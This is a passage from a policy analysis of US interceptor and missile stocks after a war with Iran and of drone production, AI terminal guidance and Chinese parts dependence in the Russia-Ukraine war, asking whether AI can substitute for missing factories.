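| Patriot (PAC-3) | 1,060–1,430 | About 650 | 2,000 | 2029 |
| THAAD | About 170–220 | 96 | 400 | End of 2029 |
| Tomahawk | More than 1,000 | Under 200 | More than 1,000 | Late 2030 |
| JASSM | About 1,100 | Nearly 500 (average purchases) | Already near its maximum | Within about a year |

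American forces fired 27 to 37 Patriots a day, while the factory made fewer than two a day. About half of that output goes to other countries. The United States received 172 Patriots in its 2026 fiscal year, according to Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026).

THAAD stocks were already low. Ynet's *US used 25% of its THAAD interceptors to defend Israel against Iran* reports that the United States fired 100 to 150 interceptors, about a quarter of its stock, in the 12-day war of June 2025 and expected to receive only 12 new ones that year.

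Inventories are secret, so all these estimates are uncertain. In July 2026, CSIS analysts estimated that 759 to 827 Patriots remained, roughly a third of the prewar stock, but CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* says that the United States has used about half.

The difference between the two ground-attack missiles suggests that complexity alone doesn't explain slow replacement. Both are sophisticated, and the United States used over a thousand of each. But it had bought nearly 500 JASSMs a year for a decade, compared with an average of 86 Tomahawks, so the JASSM had a busy production line and large deliveries on the way. After the Cold War, the US defence industry shrank and reorganized to produce efficiently at peacetime rates, with little spare capacity.

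Spending more now adds few missiles in the near term. CSIS estimates that about 52 months pass between a budget request and the last delivery, including three years or more from contract to first missile. Pentagon agreements with manufacturers aim to triple Patriot production and quadruple THAAD production (Giangreco, 2026, *Lockheed Martin, General Dynamics get framework deals to surge Patriot, THAAD production*). Lockheed Martin's existing buildings and tools could turn out 2,000 Patriots a year with extra shifts, but the company first has to hire workers and overcome shortages of parts. AI could help by guiding new workers or finding other suppliers, because the assembly plant isn't what limits production.

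A country with a finished design can still wait years for weapons. In July 2026, Ukraine discussed building its own version of the Patriot interceptor under licence from Lockheed Martin. Defense One (2026) reports that even with a deal, Ukraine would get no usable missiles until 2030.

### Expensive interceptors against cheap drones

The United States runs short of interceptors fastest when the attacking weapons are cheap. Its LUCAS attack drone, a copy of Iran's Shahed-136, costs about $35,000, used here as a rough price for the original. American and Gulf pilots shot down some of Iran's drones with AMRAAM air-to-air missiles, which cost $1.03 million each. If an AMRAAM hits 80 percent of the time, the defender fires an average of 1.25 missiles per drone destroyed and spends about $1.29 million, or 37 times the price of the drone.

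Firing may still make sense. If the drone has a 50 percent chance of destroying a $10 million radar, letting it through costs $5 million on average. But Iran launched more than 2,000 drones in the first four days of the war. At $35,000 each, 2,000 drones would cost $70 million, while destroying them all with AMRAAMs would cost about $2.6 billion. A rich country can afford that for a few days, but not for years against an enemy that keeps building drones. The US military has developed cheaper defences, including small interceptor drones and a laser seeker for an existing helicopter rocket, but it didn't have enough of them.

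Ballistic missiles are harder to stop, and CSIS sees no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD. In that case, the price of an interceptor matters less than how many are left. A stock lasts for:

days = stock / (interceptors fired per day − interceptors made per day)

Suppose a defender has 800 Patriot interceptors and receives the factory's whole output of 650 a year, or 1.8 a day. An enemy fires 20 ballistic missiles a day, and the defender launches two interceptors at each. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting, independently of the other, the pair stops 96 percent of the missiles. The stock lasts about 21 days, and doubling the factory's output would extend that to only about 22.

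Better software could do more by letting the defender fire one interceptor, check the result and fire a second only after a miss. The defender would then use an average of 1.2 interceptors per missile instead of two and still stop 96 percent of missiles, and the stock would last 36 days. This works only if radars can detect a miss in time for a second shot, which they often can't do with fast ballistic missiles. A defender without that time could fire just one interceptor at each missile, but then about four missiles a day would get through instead of one. CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* warns that low stocks may force the United States and its partners to take more risks of this kind.

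Once the stock is gone, the defence can fire only the interceptors that the factory is still making. At 1.8 new interceptors a day, even the better software could stop only one or two of the 20 missiles. Ukraine has already reached this point. On 1 August 2026, Russia fired 27 ballistic missiles at Ukraine, which shot down one. President Zelenskyy said the country had no interceptors for its Patriot systems, according to NPR's *The soaring demand for Patriot missiles, from the Middle East to Ukraine* (2026).

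Attacking the launchers can also save interceptors. After a week of American and allied strikes, Iran was launching 83 percent fewer drones and 90 percent fewer ballistic missiles per day. As Iran's air defences collapsed, the United States could also replace most of its scarce long-range missiles with ordinary bombs fitted with JDAM guidance kits. A bomb with its kit costs less than $100,000, compared with $2.6 million for a JASSM with the same 1,000-pound payload. But the aircraft has to fly much closer to the target, so this substitution requires aircraft and control of the air.

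### Whether guidance replaces factories

Better bomb guidance has substituted for factories. The JDAM guidance kit is small and fits bombs that the country already has. Guided bombing needs so many fewer bombs that a few plants making kits can replace many that make explosives and casings. CSIS counts JDAMs among the weapons with acceptable stocks even after the war with Iran.

For interceptors, guidance mostly shifts the shortage to other factories. No number of unguided rockets would reliably stop a ballistic missile, so a country has to get guided interceptors and their radars from a few specialized plants. The United States has received only 13 THAAD radars. *The U.S. Munitions Crisis*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that relying on such hard-to-produce weapons is a weakness when an enemy with more weapons may overwhelm a country with better ones.

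Better guidance can also help only up to a point, because no weapon can hit more than 100 percent of the time. Guidance greatly reduced the number of bombs needed in the past because unguided bombs almost always missed. In 2007, Watts already considered accuracy a largely solved problem for most targets. If B's missiles hit half the time, even perfect guidance would make each of A's missiles only twice as effective as one of B's. A's 1,000 missiles would then destroy half as many fixed targets as B's 4,000. Better information about where hidden or moving targets are could increase A's advantage per missile, since even a perfectly guided missile misses if it is sent to the wrong place.

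A would therefore probably gain more from using its AI to design cheap guidance for weapons that ordinary factories can make than from using it to perfect the missiles its ten plants produce. Ukraine has taken this approach with small drones.

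## Drones in the Russia-Ukraine war: fast software, mass production and imported parts

Russia and Ukraine have spent more than four years doing what A would have to do in a long war. Both have repeatedly changed their drones' software and needed far more drones than they could make at the start. The war is therefore a test of how far quick thinking can make up for missing hardware, although many of the figures are claims by governments with reasons to exaggerate.

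### How many drones each side makes

Most of Ukraine's drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through video goggles, usually into the target. Russia makes these too, but its best-documented production is of long-range drones, mainly the Geran, its version of Iran's Shahed.

| Year | Ukraine, mostly small drones | Russia, long-range drones |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 5,000 | First Shaheds in use, no mass production |
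| 2023 | No comparable figure | 2,738 at the main plant |
| 2024 | Nearly 2 million | Over 10,000 |
| 2025 | 4 to 4.5 million | Over 6,000 planned at the second plant alone |
| 2026 | 5–6 million (forecast), 8–9 million (November estimate) or 10 million a year (official claim) | Over 6,000 a month, or about 10,000 with decoys and reconnaissance drones (official Ukrainian claim) |
| Target | 20 million a year (official claim) | Orders above 100,000 a year (official Ukrainian claim) |

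Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study that draws on 38 interviews, gives the Ukrainian figures for 2022 and the higher figure for 2025. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* gives the figure for 2024. Output grew about 900-fold between 2022 and 2025, but only a little more than doubled from 2024 to 2025.

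Estimates of Ukraine's drone production in 2026 differ. In July, President Zelenskyy claimed that Ukraine produces 10 million drones a year, according to Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, in *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, expected 5 to 6 million, while RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* put FPV drones alone at 8 to 9 million. The defence ministry says that deliveries to its procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025, according to Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*. If all Ukrainian production had grown that much, it would exceed 15 million this year, more than Zelenskyy claims, so the agency has probably taken over some of the buying from others.

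Euromaidan Press (2025) gives the Russian figures for 2023 and 2024. The 2025 plan comes from documents obtained by Reuters and described in Defence Blog's *Russia ramps up kamikaze drone production with Chinese help*. The lower 2026 figure appears in Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively — and affordably* (2026), which covers a study by the British defence institute RUSI. The higher 2026 figure and the size of Russia's orders are Ukrainian intelligence claims reported in NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026).

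Reported Russian losses provide a rough check on the production estimates. Ukraine says it hit 408,000 Russian drones between January and late October 2026, and that it has video of every hit (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026)). The total includes more than 35,000 Shahed-type drones, or about 3,600 a month. If the count is right, Russia must be making thousands of Shahed-type drones each month, whichever estimate is closer.

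### How the adaptation cycle works

A typical cycle begins when something new appears at the front, such as a jammer that cuts the radio link between pilots and their drones. Units record what happened and tell developers, who change the software, the radio or the tactics. Units try the change in combat, and if it works, commanders spread it to other units. The enemy then studies the change and begins to respond.

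Ukraine has built a data system around this loop. Its soldiers recorded 1.8 million mission results in September 2026, and the defence ministry uses verified hits to decide which solutions to spread. Small Wars Journal's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), which summarizes a CSIS report, describes a similar method in Russia, which tests available AI tools in combat and then scales up what works.

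The drone analyst Samuel Bendett estimated that both sides renewed their drones and defences every two weeks to three months, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Molloy reports that Ukrainian developers make major changes to long-range drones every four to six weeks, with smaller changes in between.

At that pace, the value of a change depends heavily on how quickly it reaches the troops. Suppose an improvement stops working 12 weeks after the enemy first meets it. A software update that reaches every unit in one week gives 11 weeks of full benefit, while a new part that takes ten weeks to manufacture and distribute gives two.

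Ukraine copied Russia's fibre-optic drones quickly but had to wait about two years for suppliers to make enough cheap fibre. Because jammers block radio, Russia began steering some FPV drones through a thin glass fibre that unwinds behind them. A Ukrainian radio specialist first documented one in March 2024, and Ukraine had copied it a week later. A Ukrainian company had already built such a drone in 2022, but the price of fibre was a problem. One of Molloy's interviewees put it at $1,000 for 500 metres, or $2,000 a kilometre. By March 2026, a Chinese seller was quoting about $30 a kilometre, according to Nordsint's *Gone fishing* (2026), an investigation of Russia's suppliers.

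Sometimes a cheap change on one side forces the other to build a lot of hardware. FPV drones now use a much wider range of radio frequencies than they did in 2023, so an army needs many more jammers to cover them all. Molloy finds that jamming along the front still leaves gaps. An AI that helped A's engineers find such changes could use up B's factory capacity without A building anything.

Neither side has kept an overall lead for long. Russia gained ground throughout 2025, and Horowitz and colleagues credit Ukraine's larger and better drone operations with reversing that trend in 2026. The Institute for the Study of War also judges, in *Ukraine’s Intermediate Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks*, that Ukraine has regained the advantage in drones, but expects this to last only until Russian innovation catches up.

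CSIS suggests that a lead in drone software could last longer than a lead in hardware. Each side can copy the other's hardware within weeks, but encryption makes the software on a captured drone much harder to copy. If this holds, AI guidance would be worth more to A than a better airframe that B could copy.

### What AI guidance did to hit rates

Most FPV attacks fail. The pilot may lose the radio link in the last few hundred metres, where jamming is often strongest, or may misjudge a moving target. With AI guidance, the pilot chooses the target from farther away and the drone flies the final stretch itself, so losing the link during that stretch no longer ruins the attack.

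CSIS reports that this guidance raises the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. These figures rest on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell such systems. Nobody ran a trial with similar drones, pilots and targets. Units may also save their guided drones for the most suitable targets, which would make the gain look larger than it is.

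If each drone succeeds with probability p, an army needs 1/p drones per success on average. The table uses the midpoint of each CSIS range. Its last column shows how many drones an army must send for at least a 90 percent chance of one or more successes, if failures are independent.

| Attack | Success rate | Drones per success | Drones for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, without AI guidance | 15% | 6.7 | 15 |
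| Highly skilled pilot, without AI guidance | 40% | 2.5 | 5 |
| With AI guidance | 75% | 1.3 | 2 |

AI guidance would thus cut the number of drones needed per success by 80 percent compared with typical attacks, but by only 47 percent compared with attacks by highly skilled pilots. These figures use the middle of each range. With the ends of the ranges, the saving over typical attacks is between 3.5-fold and 8-fold. CSIS states in its summary that strikes become three to four times as likely to succeed, which is closer to the low end, and that one or two drones can often do the work of eight or nine, which is closer to the high end.

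Even a fivefold saving would greatly help a country short of factories. Two million guided drones would achieve as many successes as ten million ordinary ones, the number Zelenskyy says Ukraine now makes in a year. But success here means hitting within what operators call a reasonable radius, so the drone will probably hit the tank, though perhaps not where the armour is weakest.

In 2024, guidance was too rare to have such an effect. Ukraine started buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million it built. If those had succeeded 75 percent of the time and the rest 15 percent, Ukraine would have had about 2 percent more successes. At a constant success rate, the rise in output from 2 million to 4.5 million drones a year later would have increased successes by 125 percent. Guidance has spread since then, but up to that point most of the growth in Ukraine's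 drone power came from building more drones.

Each guided drone also needs a small computer and a suitable camera, and fitting one company's system to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month. If the extra equipment doubled the price of a drone but guidance cut the number of drones needed per success to a fifth, each success would still cost 60 percent less. Guidance would help less if the small computers were scarce.

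As with guided bombs, better aim can add little more, because a drone that already succeeds 75 percent of the time can improve that rate by at most a third.

### Interceptor drones and faster targets

Interceptor drones have saved Ukraine many expensive missiles. Each costs between $1,000 and $5,000, while an air-defence missile can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. According to Molloy, an FPV drone first destroyed a fixed-wing drone in February 2024. Ukraine made 100,000 interceptors in 2025 and was supplying 1,500 a day early in 2026. One Ukrainian brigade says interceptors now account for a third of the Russian air targets Ukraine destroys.

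Interceptor drones work only as part of a larger system. Radars find the attacking drone, software passes on its position, and a trained crew guides the interceptor. Without the radar data, operators struggle to find targets at long distances in darkness or fog. Ukraine has also begun letting operators control interceptors from hundreds of kilometres away, so a crew in Lviv can help defend another city. Each skilled operator can therefore do more, but a city still needs its own radars and a stock of interceptors nearby.

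Russia responded with faster drones. It first used jet-powered versions of the Shahed in June 2025, and by mid-2026 they were a constant threat, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is firing more missiles and drones than Ukraine can stop*. They fly at 370 to more than 500 km/h. A Ukrainian air force spokesman said in July that interceptors that fly at up to 300 km/h could not catch them, so Ukraine needed missiles again (Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s drone barrages slowed in June. Its bombers are worn out*).

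Better software can improve an interceptor's aim and help it take off sooner, but it can't make a slow interceptor catch a faster drone from behind. For that, Ukraine has to design, test and manufacture faster interceptors.

This shift to new hardware took Russia much longer than a software update. According to UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000*, Russia took about two and a half years to go from experimental jet drones to producing 3,000 a month. Rozouvan's *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages* (2026) reports that propeller drones still outnumbered jets overall in August 2026, though jets made up two-thirds of some attacks.

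The jets have made the defence somewhat less effective. Ukraine stopped 91.5 percent of drones in May 2026 and 90.1 percent in June, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Euromaidan Press reports a rate of 86.6 percent for another month of 2026 and attributes the decline partly to jets. At that rate, 134 of every 1,000 attacking drones get through, compared with 85 at the May rate, an increase of 58 percent.

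Fighter jets can catch the faster drones. Ukraine's Western-made fighters have shot down well over 2,500 drones and decoys, in part with cannon and cheap rockets. This saves scarce missiles, but the aircraft's limited flying hours become the new constraint. RUSI's Justin Bronk warns that hunting drones uses up those hours, and recommends saving the fighters for cruise missiles and other targets that cheaper weapons can't reliably stop.

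### Parts from China

Ukraine designs and assembles most of its own drones, but many of the parts come from China. Horowitz and colleagues report that nearly all Ukrainian drones relied on Chinese components in the first year of the war, and that the share had fallen to around 38 percent by 2025. Molloy, however, finds that Ukraine depends almost totally on China for magnets, motors, microelectronics and processors.

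Both could be right if Ukraine has replaced frames, radios and other parts that are easier to make. Some Ukrainian manufacturers now make at least 80 percent of their components in Ukraine or buy them from Ukrainian suppliers. But a drone with nine Ukrainian parts out of ten still can't fly without a motor, which needs magnets, and AI guidance can't substitute for a missing motor.

China has banned the sale of key drone parts and microelectronics to Ukraine, CSIS reports. The effect is clearest for optical fibre. According to a Washington Post headline quoted in Euromaidan Press' *WSJ* (2025), China shipped 72 miles of fibre to Ukraine and 328,000 miles to Russia. At 20 kilometres per drone, near the middle of the usual range in January 2026, that would equip about six Ukrainian drones and about 26,000 Russian ones. Ukraine has obtained more fibre than the official shipments suggest, because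 its companies also buy Chinese spools and rewind them in Ukraine. They have started making fibre too, but drawing tens of kilometres of it from raw materials takes specialized machinery.

Access to Chinese fibre helped Russia gain an advantage from a design that Ukraine could copy in a week. Axe (2026), in *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*, reports that most Russian FPV drones now use fibre. CEPA's *The US Must Beware the Deepening China Russia Axis* says Chinese exports of fibre and lithium batteries made mass production possible. Even a friendly supplier doesn't guarantee a low price. A different seller told Nordsint that it had lost five clients in a month because of a price rise. At $30 a kilometre, 20 kilometres of fibre cost about $600.

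Russia also depends on Chinese parts for its long-range drones. Frontelligence Insight used trade data to show that production that Moscow calls fully Russian often consists of assembling Chinese parts (*Shaheds, Dollars, and Beijing*). The main plant relies on China for at least 41 components, including engines, and ISW concludes that Russia could not maintain its production pace without them (Ukrinform's *ISW says Russia cannot maintain Shahed drone production pace without Chinese components*).

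Some of these parts are cheap. In 2024, China supplied more than 685,000 engine components for Russia's Shaheds, worth about $0.9 million in total, or about $1.30 each, according to BlackSeaNews' *Китай допоміг Росії вийти на виробництво щомісяця у Алабузі*, which cites a CSIS study. A part that makes up a tiny share of production costs can therefore stop production if nobody else can supply it in time.

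Western sanctions have not stopped the flow of foreign parts, partly because governments rarely sanction the same firms at the same time. Russia has also redesigned its drones to need fewer of them. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* finds that reducing that need was the main reason for several changes at the country's second drone plant, in Izhevsk. Design work has eased the plant's parts shortage, but its drones still use Chinese engines.

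### How Russia scaled up its drone plants

Russia makes most of its Gerans in the Alabuga industrial zone in Tatarstan, more than 1,300 kilometres from Ukraine. The plant's original contract was for 6,000 drones by September 2025. In 2024, the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the plant was making almost 20 per working day, twice the required rate, according to Iran Watch's *Alabuga Drone Plant*.

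By early 2026, Alabuga was reportedly making more than 5,500 drones a month, according to CSIS. If both estimates are right, output grew about twelvefold in roughly two years, doubling about every six to seven months. This is as fast as Binder's most favourable estimates for a fully automated economy, but Alabuga didn't have to reproduce its suppliers. China provided parts and machine tools, including a production line for the drones' bodies. North Korea reportedly agreed to send up to 12,000 workers and engineers.

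Earlier forecasts of the plant's maximum output were far too low. In September 2024, the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) calculated that Alabuga could supply another 4,700 drones over the following year if it kept getting foreign electronics. The plant now makes more than that in a month.

The Alabuga zone grew by a further 340 hectares in the year to May 2026, as satellite images in Kyiv Post's *Russia Expands Alabuga Drone Factory by 340 Hectares* show. Zoria (2026), in *Russia built five more halls for the drones it assembles*, reports new production halls. Leaked documents describe a carbon-fibre plant that could provide 28,000 more drone bodies a year and raise Russia's Shahed-type output by 78 percent by 2029 (Vivdych (2026), in *Russia’s secret drone math*). The three-year wait shows how slowly a country expands its supply of materials when it makes them itself.

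Ukraine's long-range drone campaign has also grown quickly, from 110 launches in January 2024 to about 7,000 in March 2026, according to Molloy. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) puts production at about 300 a day, with a goal of 1,000. Reaching that goal would more than triple the number of engines, airframes and warheads Ukraine needs, however good the drones' navigation software becomes.

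### What software replaced, and what set the limit

Artillery is the clearest case of information replacing hardware. When a drone shows gunners where each shell lands, they can often destroy a target with a few rounds instead of dozens. Ukraine has also used FPV drones in place of artillery when it ran short of shells. According to Molloy's figures, small drones now cause about 80 percent of battlefield casualties. Both uses save shells but use up drones, so the army still needs factories, although they are different and simpler.

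AI has replaced people more completely than parts. CSIS reports that AI does 99 percent of the human work in some tasks, such as extracting intelligence from recorded sound and text. AI has also cut the time needed to train an operator on a drone with autonomous features to between 30 minutes and a day. Faster training matters because skilled operators are scarce and the enemy targets them. Schmidt (2025), an investor in companies that supply drones to Ukraine, wrote with a co-author that the number of skilled operators determines a unit's power.

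Suppose a unit receives 100 drones a day but has only enough skilled operators to fly 40. Software that let less experienced soldiers fly the other 60 would increase the number flown by 150 percent without any additional drones. If the unit received only 40 drones a day, easier controls would not increase the number flown, although better guidance could still increase the number of hits.

Lack of money currently limits Ukraine's drone industry as a whole even more. Horowitz and colleagues report that between $25 billion and $40 billion of Ukraine's defence production capacity is underused for lack of capital. A Ukrainian deputy defence minister said in June that industry could make up to 20 million drones a year if allies paid for them. In October, 15.4 billion euros of the EU defence support available to Ukraine by the end of 2026 was still unspent, so slow payments and contracts may be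 part of the problem. Better AI or more workshops would not raise output much while existing workshops are idle.

Drones haven't made up for Ukraine's shortage of Patriot interceptors. Ukraine shot down 41 percent of ballistic missiles in June 2026 and none in an attack on 6 July, even though its interceptor drones were stopping large numbers of Shaheds.

### Why the case may not apply to missiles and ships

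Drones are unusually well suited to rapid redesign. A small one is cheap enough to test to destruction, carries no crew, and has to survive only one flight. Ukraine has more than 500 drone manufacturers, which can try many designs at once, and a failed design costs little. If A tested a new rocket motor in the same way, each failure might use up weeks of work and a large part of a year's supply.

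Small drones also need few specialized facilities. Ukraine's drone industry has no equivalent of a large shipyard or an advanced American missile factory, so Russian strikes have done little lasting damage to its production. Hundreds of workshops can assemble drones, but they couldn't divide up the casting of large rocket motors or the assembly of a submarine hull. Substituting AI for missing factories should be easier where existing workshops can do most of the work.

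The United States has the world's leading AI companies and plenty of money, but as of June 2026 its military had received fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 systems it had ordered through a new programme for cheap drones. The delay shows that leading the world in AI doesn't by itself give a country a large drone industry. It doesn't prove that AI can't help, because the programme had only just begun and the country was under less pressure than Ukraine.

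Neither Russia nor Ukraine has had to manage without factories. Many of the factories that made their motors, magnets, batteries and fibre were in China, where neither side could bomb them. The war therefore shows how quickly a country can turn ideas into weapons when it can buy most of the difficult parts, but a country fighting China would lose its Chinese suppliers on the first day.
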